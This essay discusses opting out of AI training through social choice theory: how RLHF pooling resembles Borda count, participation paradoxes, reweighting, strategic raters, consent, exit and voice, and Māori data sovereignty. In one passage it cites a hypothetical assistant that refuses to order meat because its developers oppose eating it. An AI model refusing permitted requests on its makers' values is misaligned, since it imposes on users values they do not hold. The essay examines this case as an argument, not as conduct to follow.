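Under Borda count, B wins if everyone votes, but if the ten stay home, their last choice, C, wins. Staying home therefore hurts them, although it helped them under instant runoff with the same voters and preferences.

Whenever adding a voter's ballot changes the winner from C to B, that ballot must have given B more points than C, which means the voter prefers B.

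*Participation Incentives in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Bullinger, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends this to elections in which voters approve several candidates for a committee. Under scoring rules, even a group acting together can't gain by abstaining. Under most rules that fill the seats one at a time, abstaining can help, sometimes a great deal. For example, a voter may approve only one of the elected members if she votes, but all except one if she abstains. Bullinger and colleagues also prove that working out whether abstaining would help is computationally hard in general, so few voters could abstain strategically.

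Averages also penalise people for leaving. Suppose three people place their ideal level of bluntness at 2, 4 and 9 on a scale from 1 to 10. The average is 5. If the person at 9 leaves, it falls to 3, and if the person at 2 leaves, it rises to 6.5. When someone at x leaves a group of n people with average m, the average moves by

(m − x)/(n − 1),

which is always away from x. A nurse who wants gentler answers and withholds her rating in protest therefore pushes the average towards bluntness.

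The choice of voting rule can affect the outcome far more than one person's absence. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 ballots on three options, where C wins under Borda count, A wins under instant runoff, and B wins under ranked pairs, a Condorcet-consistent rule.

### When RLHF behaves like Borda count

RLHF doesn't require anyone to rank a full list of answers. But *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when comparisons are pooled from people with different preferences, the reward model ranks answers in the same order as Borda count, under certain conditions. An answer's Borda score here is the share of people who prefer it to each other answer, averaged over those other answers. Of the 105 voters, 50 prefer B to A and 65 prefer B to C, so B's score is (50 + 65)/210, or 55%. C scores 52% and A scores 43%.

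The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the average probability the reward model gives an answer of beating each rival equals the average share of people who preferred that answer. A higher reward always produces a higher average probability, so the answer with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the idealised conditions. The developer must know what share of the population prefers each answer in every pair, and the reward model must be free to give each answer any score. In practice, developers have comparisons from a small sample of people on a small sample of pairs, and the reward model has to generalise from those. Stanford's textbook chapter adds that the link can break if some kinds of answer come up more often than others, if different people judge different pairs,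 or if the sigmoid formula doesn't describe how people choose.

The mix of answers being compared can change the winner even if nobody leaves. Suppose the untuned model writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, and the developer draws pairs from those answers. If a comparison between two copies of the same answer counts as a tie, C now scores 58% and B 51%, because C does well against A and A comes up often. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model can write the same answer in many slightly different ways, and that the number of versions in the sample can also affect the rewards.

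A rater who sees only some of the pairs also loses Borda count's guarantee that taking part never hurts. Suppose B leads, just ahead of C, and a nurse who ranks the answers A, B, C sees only A and B. She honestly picks A, which lowers B's reward relative to C's. C, her last choice, can then take the lead, which is a worse result for her than if she hadn't rated at all.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace the individual judgements on each pair with the majority's choice before training begins. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. An answer that wins all of its contests, called a Condorcet winner, always ranks first under this rule. The rule is therefore Condorcet-consistent, and Moulin's theorem applies. With four or more possible answers and at least 12 raters, there is some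 set of preferences for which a rater would do better by not taking part. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF is also Condorcet-consistent if a single person judges each comparison.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that RLHF without the penalty for diverging from the starting model always produces the answer with the highest Borda score. In the painkiller vote, B leads C by only 115 points to 110. If the ten voters did not vote, a chatbot trained this way would switch from always giving the figure with a warning to always referring people to a pharmacist.

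Borda count also ignores how much a preference matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. RLHF on the users' feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money. If some of the low-income students also opt out, the ratings contain even less evidence that anyone wanted the information.

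### Pooled ratings as a lottery among raters

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe what happens when a model reproduces the spread of opinion among its raters instead of always giving the top answer. They show that when each query has two possible answers, RLHF on pooled comparisons benefits each person, on average over all queries, exactly as much as a lottery would. For each query, the lottery picks a rater at random and gives the answer that rater would choose.

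In the original painkiller example, 30 of 100 raters preferred the plain figure, so the lottery gives that answer 30% of the time. If the nurse leaves, its share falls to 29 out of 99, or 29.3%. The other 99 raters split her 1% chance of being picked. As long as she always picks the answer she prefers, she can't gain by leaving, because that would replace her choice with a mix of other people's.

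The weights in this lottery come from the list of raters. If a developer recruits twice as many engineers as nurses, even if unintentionally, the lottery is twice as likely to pick an engineer as a nurse. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that the usual method already fixes people's weights implicitly, "through who enters the labeling pool".

Their result depends on two assumptions. The training queries must have the same mix as the queries people ask later, and each person's preferences must be a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, such as how long or how cautious an answer is. They tested the second assumption by adding squared features. On choices about which patient should get a kidney, adding these features predicted people's answers better but changed the conclusions little. On the other three datasets, adding them gave no clear improvement.

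Wojtowicz and colleagues also define a measure of the effect of one person's absence. They take the benefit person m gets from a model trained with person n included, and subtract the benefit m gets when n is left out and everyone else's weights are scaled up to fill the gap. This is a version of the absence test that measures how much people gain or lose instead of how much the answers change.

The measure is hard to estimate from a few dozen choices. The researchers split each person's choices into two random halves and compared the estimates from each half. The correlation was 0.90 for people who had each made several hundred choices about kidneys, but only 0.46 for 19 people who had each made 45 choices about distributing donated food.

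Absence matters more under a proposed alternative, in which the developer maximises total benefit but guarantees that nobody falls below a certain floor. In a dataset of 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers, this guarantee protected everyone whom the ordinary methods would have harmed most. Most of the loss to others came from protecting a small number of people who needed it. If one of them left the data, she lost her guarantee and everyone else did better. A nurse with unusual preferences would therefore lose more by opting out of this system than by opting out of ordinary RLHF, and the people who stayed would have little reason to want her back.

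### Weighting the people who stay

Survey researchers often correct for missing people by giving more weight to similar people who did respond. A developer could do the same by weighting each rating when training the reward model. Whether this works depends on why people left.

Suppose a population has 500 old people and 500 young people. Answer A is supported by 80% of the old and 20% of the young, or 50% overall. In one case, 60% of the old and 20% of the young leave at random. In another, people leave because of their opinions, with 60% of A's supporters and 20% of everyone else leaving in each age group. In both cases, 600 people remain.

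| | Old people who stay | Young people who stay | A's share, unweighted | A's share, weighted by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 400 of 500 favour A | 100 of 500 favour A | 50% | 50% |
| People leave at random within each age group | 160 of 200 | 80 of 400 | 40% | 50% |
| People leave because of their views | 160 of 240 | 40 of 360 | 33% | 39% |

When people leave at random within each group, the developer can give each remaining old person a weight of 500/200, or 2.5, and each remaining young person a weight of 500/400, or 1.25. A's support returns to 50%. The result is somewhat noisier because it relies heavily on 200 people. By a standard formula, the 600 weighted ratings are about as informative as 533 unweighted ones. If only ten old people had stayed, each would have needed a weight of 50.

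When people leave because of their views, weighting by age brings measured support for A to only 39%, not the original 50%. It restores the balance between old and young, but the old people who stayed are less likely to support A than those who left. Giving each remaining supporter of A a weight of 2.5 and everyone else 1.25 would bring the result back to 50%. But the developer can't calculate those weights without knowing how many of the people who left supported A, and that information is missing.

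The developer can't detect the mistake from the remaining ratings. If two thirds of the old and a ninth of the young had supported A, and people had left at random within each group, the same 600 answers could have remained and 39% would have been correct. Without an assumption about the 400 people who left, the developer knows only that A's true support lies between 20%, if none of them favoured it, and 60%, if all of them did.

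Weighting by finer groups can help. If nurses were more likely both to leave and to favour A, weighting by occupation would correct for that. But no set of group weights can correct for people in the same group leaving at different rates because of their values. The developer would have to ask some of the people who left what they prefer, for instance in a follow-up survey.

Such departures from AI training are reasonable to expect, because the publishers who blocked crawlers differed so much from the rest, though comparable evidence on chatbot users is missing. Refusing to train an AI system can itself express a view about AI, so weighting is least trustworthy on questions about AI, such as how freely a chatbot should use what people tell it.

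### Raters who exaggerate

The people who stay may also misreport what they want. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Bullinger and colleagues describe participation as a variant of this requirement in which abstaining is the only possible manipulation.

Averages satisfy participation but aren't strategyproof. If the person at 9 in the group of three claims to want 10, the average rises from 5 to 5.3, closer to what she wants, while the median stays at 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that raters can also have an incentive to misreport when their ratings are pooled. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that people who understand the rule could also influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide.

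Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled RLHF is strategyproof in their model if raters always pick the answer they prefer. But people with mild preferences are usually less consistent. Someone who would honestly choose an answer 70% of the time can gain by choosing it every time, which makes her preference look stronger than it is.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much damage this can do. Its simplest example has two raters and two answers. The answers are scored on two features, which could be brevity and caution. Answer a scores 0.5 on both, while answer b scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on caution. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about caution. If both are honest, a has a total value of 1 and b has 0.75, so the developer chooses a.

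If the rater who likes brevity pretends to dislike caution as strongly as the other rater likes it, their views on caution cancel out. That leaves a with 0.5 and b with 0.75, so the developer chooses b. The dishonest rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the honest rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. For one existing method, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

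They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can do k times worse than the best possible result. With ten raters, people might get only a tenth of the benefit they could have had. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

That is a worst case, and results may be better with real preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that a strategyproof lottery with equal chances for everyone lost only a limited share of the possible benefit on their four datasets. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly disagreed about how much something mattered and seldom about whether it was good or bad.

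Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that leaves raters with little to gain by lying. Their method fits a separate reward function to each rater and estimates how uncertain each one is. It then takes the median across raters for every feature and chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic plausible values of those medians. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. But the company must keep each person's ratings together and collect enough of them to cover a wide range of answers, so the method is a poor fit for a nurse who wants to reveal as little as possible.

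The method also can't correct for people who never rated anything. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters are representative of the population whose preferences the developer wants to follow. Suppose five people place their ideal level of bluntness at 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9, so the median is 7. If the people at 7 and 8 opt out, the median of the remaining three is 4. This shift occurs even if all three tell the truth and none could gain by lying.

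## Whether people have a right to stay out of collective values

Opting out can change a shared chatbot for everyone who uses it, which is one reason to doubt that anyone has a right to opt out. European law gives people some rights to refuse, but it doesn't settle how far those rights should extend when a company combines everyone else's values.

### Permission to use someone's judgments

The main argument for a right to stay out rests on consent. It holds that nobody may use a person's judgments for a new purpose without her permission, and that training is a new purpose. A nurse who asks a chatbot about painkillers wants an answer, but the developer uses the exchange to shape how the chatbot talks to millions of strangers. If both claims are true, the developer needs her permission, and she doesn't give it by leaving an opt-out setting unchanged.

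The first premise looks too strong. A baker stops making rye bread because few customers buy it, and a child learns what counts as rude by watching adults, without either of them asking permission. The nurse's rating also changes the chatbot too little for her ever to notice.

A defender of consent can answer that a small effect doesn't excuse using a person's data without permission. Someone who reads another person's diary and puts it back has wronged that person even if nothing else happens. A baker who notices what sells is different, because customers expect shops to do that. On this view, the argument for consent is strongest for a private chat about a family illness, weaker for a public blog, and weaker still for a rating the user gave knowing that the developer would train on it.

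A developer might also argue that the nurse would agree if she understood the benefits. A brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, distinguishes revealed preferences, which people act on, from ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. The developer is appealing to the nurse's ideal preferences. But she still hasn't agreed, just as a patient who would have agreed to an operation hasn't agreed to it. The developer also has a stake in guessing that she would agree, because it wants her data.

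Copyright is one model for how a refusal could work. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine that most users, when asked, say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. Adding up those answers would favour copying, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, under which a rule is justified only if no one could reasonably reject it. Such a veto would limit what the majority can decide, rather than count as one more preference to weigh against the majority's.

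A right to stay out can work for what goes into a model, because one person can withhold her ratings without stopping anyone else from giving theirs. It can't work the same way for how the model behaves, because if a developer needed permission from everyone a default might affect, a single objector could block every possible default, including the present one.

### Living with the result

A widely used model also answers the nurse's patients, her employer and the officials she deals with, so its values affect her whether or not she contributed to them. This is the shared-effects argument. Its proponents often draw a comparison to elections, in which people who don't vote still live under the government that others elect.

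The argument shows that refusing is a poor way to escape. It shows that people ought to take part only if we also assume that anyone who has to live with a decision should help to make it. Most democracies don't enforce such a duty. Even in Australia, where voting is compulsory, voters can hand in a blank paper because the ballot is secret.

Someone who stays home on election day can help vote out the government next time, but a chatbot's users can't vote out the people who write its principles. Their silence is therefore much weaker evidence than a nonvoter's that they accept the result.

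Others conclude instead, from the same facts, that a developer may owe a say to people who can't avoid its model's values. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine a version of this argument based on coercion. For example, if an AI personal assistant refuses to order meat because its developers oppose eating it, its user is subject to values she doesn't hold, and the people who set the rules are responsible.

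Steingrüber and Baum's main doubt is whether the user lacks alternatives. If she can easily buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant, nobody has coerced her, any more than a shop that sells only vegan food coerces its customers. She would have a stronger complaint if her current assistant became the standard way to shop.

This doubt applies most strongly to people who choose their own chatbot. The existence of other chatbots is little help to a patient, who doesn't choose the system her hospital uses, or to a job applicant, who doesn't choose the one that screens her application.

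Even where a model does coerce people, a vote may not justify the coercion. Somebody has to set the rules of the vote, and some of those affected could reasonably reject them. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem. They also worry that principles everyone can accept may not be enough to guide a model. Developers would then have to add others, and the original complaint would apply again.

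### Whether users owe a contribution

According to the fairness argument, people who benefit from a shared effort should do their part. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the idea its best-known modern form in 1955. On this view, a nurse who uses a chatbot gets better answers because other people let the developer train on their chats, so she takes advantage of those people if she withholds her own.

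OpenAI makes a similar appeal by naming ChatGPT's training switch "Improve the model for everyone". The privacy researcher Jennifer King told the newsletter Big Technology that such language obscures what companies are doing "by appealing to your social good", as if anyone who refused would make the model worse.

The philosopher Robert Nozick attacked Hart's principle in 1974 with the example of a neighbourhood public address system, on which each resident spends a day playing music and telling stories. You have enjoyed listening from your window, and now it is your turn. Nozick thought you didn't owe the others a day, because they can't create a debt by giving you something you never asked for. His objection applies to a person who merely lives among chatbot users, but less to the nurse, who opens the chatbot every evening.

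Her better objection is that she would be giving her chats to a company rather than to her neighbours. That company may already charge her a subscription, and it exempts hospitals and universities by default. The same rule would also burden some people more than others, because someone who writes about her illness gives up far more by sharing her chats than someone who asks only for recipes.

The fairness argument still supports a narrower duty. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to the nurse, she probably ought to report it, since a report could protect other people with little burden on her. This duty to warn doesn't extend to her other conversations. Developers make it harder to fulfil when they train on the whole chat after a user presses thumbs-down.

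### Leaving the model to people who care less

A more troubling argument, which a reader put to WIRED's advice column in 2025, is that if the people who worry about AI opt out, they leave influence over it to those who care least.

When the people who care most about a chatbot's behaviour opt out, they lose their influence, but the overall result may change little if they are few. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users care a lot about how it behaves, and 90% of them want it to be candid even when the truth is unwelcome, compared with 60% of the others. If all 100 opt out, support for candour falls from 63% to 60%.

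The argument also depends on the assumption that people who guard their data are the ones who care about a model's values. The pattern of blocking among news publishers partly supports this, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it is true of chatbot users. A person may opt out because she discusses her divorce with the chatbot, and have no strong view about how it answers other people.

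Where the assumption holds, careful people have a reason to stay in, particularly if they can persuade others like them to do the same. That doesn't give the company a reason to ignore anyone's refusal, just as believing that a neighbour ought to vote is a reason to try to convince him but not to fill in his ballot.

Developers also take public comments, so people who withhold their data can still influence AI values. A nurse who opts out of training but sends a detailed complaint about a model's answers on painkillers may have more effect than one who leaves training on and does nothing else.

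### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave a general account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvements, which he called voice. Hirschman wrote that voice is "fatally weakened" when the customers who care most about quality leave.

In *No Exit*, Labaree (2021) argues that American public schools, as political institutions, respond to people who stay and fight rather than to people who leave. Parents who dislike a school can solve the problem for themselves by sending their children elsewhere, but they still live among the people whom the school educates.

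A shared chatbot resembles a public school in that last respect, but opting out of training is an unusual kind of exit because the nurse remains a customer. The company loses no money, but it stops learning from her chats.

| What the nurse does | Does the company lose a customer? | Does it learn what she wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves training on | No | A little, from her chats and ratings |
| Opts out but keeps using the chatbot | No | No |
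| Switches to a competitor | Yes | Only that she left |
| Opts out and complains in public | No | Yes |
| Leaves with other nurses and explains why | Yes, several | Yes |

Quietly opting out is a sensible way for a person to protect her privacy. It is a weak form of protest, because she gives up a small amount of influence without adding the pressure that leaving would.

Hirschman's critics dispute how often exit does harm. Econlib's *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario* describes parents whose departure could have improved the schools they left. A chatbot could likewise improve if the users who most enjoy flattery moved to a competitor, because the remaining users' ratings would encourage flattery less.

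*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reply to Hirschman, argues that leaders respond to unhappy members both when leaving is easy and when it is impossible. The problem arises when some people can leave and others can't. AI may be moving toward that situation. A nurse using a chatbot at home can switch to another in minutes, while a nurse whose hospital has built one into its record system can't. If the people who can leave do so, those who remain lose some of their most useful allies.

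### Wanting not to be counted

Suppose the nurse tells a developer, "I don't want you to combine my preferences with anyone else's." That is itself a preference, so a developer who respects it has arguably still counted her.

A person might want an AI to give a certain kind of answer, such as the plain figure for a painkiller dose. She might also want to limit what the developer does with her opinions about answers. Separating these two wants mostly resolves the puzzle of how a developer can honor her wish to stay out without counting her opinions. The developer can respect the limit, as a claim she has against it, without learning her view on painkillers or adding that view to the total.

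An individual's refusal to have her preferences combined with other people's has to work like a copyright holder's veto, with each person deciding about her own material. It would be a mistake to count it as a vote. If 30% of users objected and the developer held a vote, the objectors would lose 70 to 30 and have their preferences combined anyway.

The developer can leave out the nurse's chats and ratings. It can also agree not to estimate her views from those of other nurses, though that promise is hard to keep with a reward model. But it can't make her absence neutral, because leaving her out amounts to assuming that her views would have divided in the same proportions as everyone else's.

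Avoiding the effects of collective values is even harder for a clinician than withholding her data and preferences. Every chatbot has a default, because refusing to answer is also a default. Personal settings would let her escape some of the group's choices when she uses the chatbot herself, but not when her patients use it. A developer can therefore honour her wish to withhold input, but only partly her wish to avoid the effects, and it would mislead her if it presented an opt-out as freedom from other people's values.

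The nurse might instead want the developer to stop combining anybody's preferences. She would then be trying to decide what other people may do with their material, as well as her own.

### Preferences about other people's lives

Stanford's textbook chapter calls such preferences "nosy" and those that concern only a person's own experience "private". Many nosy preferences are admirable, even though the word sounds like a criticism. For example, people don't want strangers to get bomb-making instructions or a chatbot to deceive someone else's grandmother.

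In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that two modest principles can conflict when people have nosy preferences, meaning preferences about other people's personal choices. One principle is that each person should have the final say over at least one choice in her own life. The other, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society shouldn't choose the less preferred one. Sen's example involved two people and a scandalous book, but the same conflict can arise over an opt-out.

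Suppose a developer could train a chatbot on the nurse's chats, on her colleague's, or on neither. The nurse would prefer neither, but she would rather the developer used her chats than her colleague's, because he is careless about what he says about the ward. Her colleague would prefer the developer to use the nurse's chats, because he thinks they would teach the chatbot the most, but he would rather the developer used his own than none.

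| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse | Neither | Her chats | His chats |
| The colleague | Her chats | His chats | Neither |

The nurse controls her own chats, so her preference for "neither" over "her chats" should stand. The colleague controls his, so his preference for "his chats" over "neither" should stand too. Together, these choices make "his chats" the outcome, yet both people prefer "her chats" to "his chats". Any outcome the developer picks therefore overrides either someone's control of their own data or a preference they both share.

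Two users could both be better off if they made a deal in which one shares her chats and the other withholds his than if each exercised their own right to decide whether to share. But she would have to trust him to keep his side, and among millions of users nobody could negotiate all the deals.

Another solution is to accept that rights sometimes produce outcomes everyone likes less. This is easier to accept than it sounds. The nurse would rather share her own chats than have her colleague share his, but each of them was given control so that neither could decide for the other. A third solution is to ignore nosy preferences, which works here but would also exclude objections to bomb-making instructions. A developer that wants to ignore only some nosy preferences needs a way to tell which.

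### A say over preferences about oneself

Thomas Cederborg has proposed a test that came out of a debate about AI much more powerful than a chatbot. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that such an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. In one version, a delegate negotiates for each person, and if the negotiations fail, a randomly chosen person gets whatever she wants.

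Cederborg pointed out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this fallback rewards anyone who wants to hurt others. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and gave an example. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and the other 99% value the best outcome at 1 and this hell at −100. If the talks fail, the 99% face a 1% chance of −100 and at most a 99% chance of 1, for an average of at most −0.01. They would do better to accept a deal worth 0 to them, so the 1% could demand everything.

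Cederborg thinks the deeper fault is that an AI of this kind would form preferences about a person without giving that person meaningful influence over those preferences. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he uses the example of an ordinary man called Steve and suggests that the AI should count someone's preference about Steve only if it reflects concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it.

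One commenter replied that true fanatics are rare and that people who support eternal punishment would probably change their minds on reflection. Cederborg answered that the original procedure would be flawed even without fanatics. In any population, it would give extra power to whoever was most determined to hurt others, and Steve would still have no influence over the AI's goals for him.

The rule would stop a group from using an AI to punish Steve out of spite, but its first condition still allows paternalism. People who persecuted heretics often said they were saving souls. In a milder case, a majority might want chatbots to nag nurses about smoking, which would count as concern for the nurses' well-being no matter how much the nurses disliked it.

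It is also unclear when a preference is about someone. "Chatbots should be gentle with everyone" concerns the nurse, but so does nearly every opinion about a shared default. If she had to approve each one, she would come close to having a veto over anything that affects her, and such a veto would make any default impossible.

The second condition gives less protection to people who want to stay out altogether than to those who take some part. To apply it, an AI has to know what Steve would approve. If he has refused to tell it anything, it must either ask him or infer his views, and he may have been trying to prevent such inference.

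### Deciding whose values count

All these proposals assume that somebody has already decided who counts as a member of society. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Seth Baum (not the Baum who wrote with Steingrüber) calls this decision standing. He says any attempt to follow society's values also involves decisions about measurement, or how to find out what each member values, and aggregation, or how to combine the results.

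The designers can't base these decisions on society's values, because they don't know what those values are until they have decided whom to ask. Baum calls the attempt circular. It is like using a referendum to decide who may vote in that referendum.

An opt-out affects the measurement of the nurse's values, because it leaves the developer with no record of them from a particular source. It doesn't settle whether her values ought to count. Young children seldom write chatbot reviews, but a decision about how chatbots talk to children should still give weight to them. Conversely, a thousand automated accounts can produce many ratings even though none of the accounts deserves a say.

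In practice, the question of how to measure people's values is easily confused with the question of whose values should count. A developer that defines "our users' values" as whatever is in its training data has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the values of people who opted out don't count.

Someone could also bias the result on purpose by keeping opponents out. Baum lists ways people have kept their opponents from being counted, including violence against Black voters in the United States, telling rivals the wrong day to vote and refusing employees time off on election day. A company that wanted a more flattering picture of public opinion could make refusal easiest for its critics. The result would be biased even though each critic had opted out freely.

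Baum's gravest example is the genocide of Indigenous peoples. Without it, they would make up a much larger share of the world's population, especially in the Americas. He says they tend to value nonhuman life and future generations more than other populations do. An AI that gave every living person an equal vote would give those values less weight because of the genocide, even if nobody opted out and the count was perfect.

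### When a group refuses

Many Indigenous organisations assert data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their communities, lands and cultures. Their position differs from what Baum's argument might seem to imply, that developers should collect as much Indigenous data as they can.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is the best-known case in AI of a community keeping control of its data. In 2018 it asked people to read sentences aloud in Māori so it could build speech recognition for the language. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku turned down outside companies that wanted the recordings. It describes itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and it licenses its data for uses that benefit Māori.

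Schools once punished Māori children for speaking their language, and people at Te Hiku object to companies now taking that language and selling it back to them. Speakers also make a language together, so although one speaker can agree to a recording of her own voice, she probably cannot agree on everyone's behalf to what a company does with the language.

Group control raises its own problem because members disagree. A young Māori speaker may want every phone to understand her and not care who builds the software. If an organisation can refuse for her, it makes that choice without her consent, as she might accuse a company of doing. Te Hiku's position is easier to defend than a general veto because people chose to give it their recordings for a stated purpose. It controls only that collection, so she can still record herself for anyone she likes.

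Withholding data can also give a group bargaining power that one person lacks. The nurse's blog is a tiny fraction of the English text available to developers, while Te Hiku's few hundred hours of carefully labelled speech are a large share of what exists in Māori.

Te Hiku's refusal protected its own archive but did not keep the Māori language out of AI training. The training data for Whisper, the speech recognition model OpenAI released in 2022, included more than 1,300 hours of audio labelled as Māori.

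Te Hiku combined what Hirschman called exit and voice. It kept its data from companies and said why. It also built its own tools, so Māori speakers could have speech recognition without accepting someone else's. Few groups have the broadcaster, archive and engineers to do the same.

### Alignment without adding up preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question an assumption behind this whole dispute, that a model's values should come from combined preferences in the first place. The theoretical case for combining them comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He proved that if every person's preferences and the AI's all satisfy certain axioms of rationality, and the AI always agrees with a unanimous public, then its goal must be a weighted sum of everyone's:

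U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Here Uᵢ(x) is how good outcome x is for person i, and wᵢ is how much she counts. Leaving someone out completely means setting her weight to zero.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject several of the starting points. People often can't rank two options, such as a career and a family, so no single number describes what they want. Comparing one person's gain with another's loss requires a moral argument that the formula doesn't include. They also doubt that any company would build an AI that served all of humanity impartially, given pressure from its investors and government.

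They would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A general chatbot should meet the standard of a good assistant. For example, it shouldn't assume it knows what a user wants, or pretend that a hard personal choice has one correct answer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a developer who asks which of two answers is less harmful is asking for the rater's judgement about harm, not the rater's own wishes. If so, when a nurse declines to rate answers about painkillers, the developer loses her knowledge more than her vote, and may need to find other people who know the same things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters for judgements about harm from among the people whom the harm would affect most.

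Agreed standards can protect people who contribute no data or preferences. A rule against revealing private addresses covers a nurse even if she has never rated an AI's answer, and nobody has to estimate her preferences to apply it.

But somebody still has to decide who has standing to take part in the negotiation, and Steingrüber and Baum's worry about thin agreement applies here too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose having many AI systems with different standards, so that fewer questions would need a single answer for everybody. This would help the nurse less at work, where her hospital has chosen the system for her, than at home, where she can choose her own.

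Adding up preferences can hide some of what people said, as a project in Montréal illustrates. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes work with 30 community organisations to train an image generator on residents' views of what makes a good public space. People compared pairs of pictures on six criteria, including comfort and inclusivity. The training method needed one winner from each pair, so Mushkani took the majority across the criteria and didn't train on neutral answers.

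In a later test with 2,100 comparisons, residents preferred the trained model's picture 700 times and the original model's 300 times. They were neutral in the other 1,100. Residents therefore chose the trained model in 70% of the comparisons where they had a preference, but in only a third of all comparisons. Neutral answers were most common for inclusivity and diversity, which participants found hard to judge from a picture.

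Mushkani argues that a city should treat such results as a reason for more discussion and not force them into a single score. He proposes that the city record where people disagree and require deliberation before using a contested measure to justify a decision. One advantage of this process over a training switch is that the nurse could object to the whole exercise and have her objection kept on record.

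## Designing opt-outs that keep people represented

When the nurse refused to let the company train on her chats, the company also lost a source of information about what she wants from its chatbot. Whoever collects preferences can reduce this loss. Suppose the company's staff are deciding whether the chatbot should give the plain figure for a painkiller dose (answer A) or refer people to a pharmacist. They want to respect every refusal and still hear from the people who refused.

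### Separate permissions for separate uses

The cheapest step is to stop treating one switch as the answer to every question. The staff could ask the nurse separately whether they may:

- store her chats so that she can return to them
- train a model on her chats
- train on her ratings, without the conversation around them
- invite her to surveys and consultations
- include her consultation answers in a public dataset.

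She might accept only the first and the fourth. Refusing training must not take her off the invitation list, and answering a survey must not make her chats available for training again, the way pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button does on most chatbots.

Creative Commons, the non-profit behind many open licences, made a similar case for published work in August 2024. It argued that a plain yes or no was too coarse, and suggested signals such as "Train, but disclose that you trained on my content" or permission only for developers who use renewable energy. It didn't intend these signals to be legally enforceable. Conditions are also harder to check than a refusal, since a blogger can't find out whether a developer used renewable energy for training.

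The main objection to asking about each use of data separately is that more questions will confuse people more. Many people don't know that their chatbot has even one training switch, so if it had five, they might leave them all at their defaults without reading them. Designers can reduce this problem by asking about each use when it comes up, with no answer preselected, and by keeping a single button that refuses every use.

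Companies could also add an optional question about why someone is refusing. In Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues' *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), 12 researchers who used language models in their work discussed how they would like to influence the models' behaviour, and their ideas included deliberately not engaging. The participants came from the organisers' own academic networks, so the study can't show how common this is. But some people who stay away may be trying to tell the company something, and the company can't learn what from an empty record.

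### Surveying the people who leave

Suppose 30% of users have refused training. Among those who stayed, 40% prefer answer A. The staff pick 1,000 leavers at random, all of them reply, and 60% prefer A. The estimate for all users is

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%.

The leavers' figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. Because leavers are only 30% of users, this adds about 0.9 points of uncertainty to the combined estimate. Counting only the stayers would have put A at 40%, so a fairly small survey removes a six-point error. The survey works even when people left because of their views, a source of bias that reweighting by age or occupation can't correct.

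It also fails for people who refuse the survey. In the next table, support for A stays at 60% among those who reply, and only the number of replies out of 1,000 changes. The low end of each range assumes that everyone who didn't reply opposes A, and the high end assumes that they all favour it.

| Leavers who reply | Possible support for A among the 1,000 | Possible support among all users |
|---|---|---|
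| 1,000 | 60% | 46% |
| 900 | 54% to 64% | 44% to 47% |
| 400 | 24% to 84% | 35% to 53% |
| 100 | 6% to 96% | 30% to 57% |

The true values are probably well inside these ranges, and a low response rate doesn't prove that the people who didn't reply differ from those who did. But with 400 replies, the staff can't rule out that most users prefer A.

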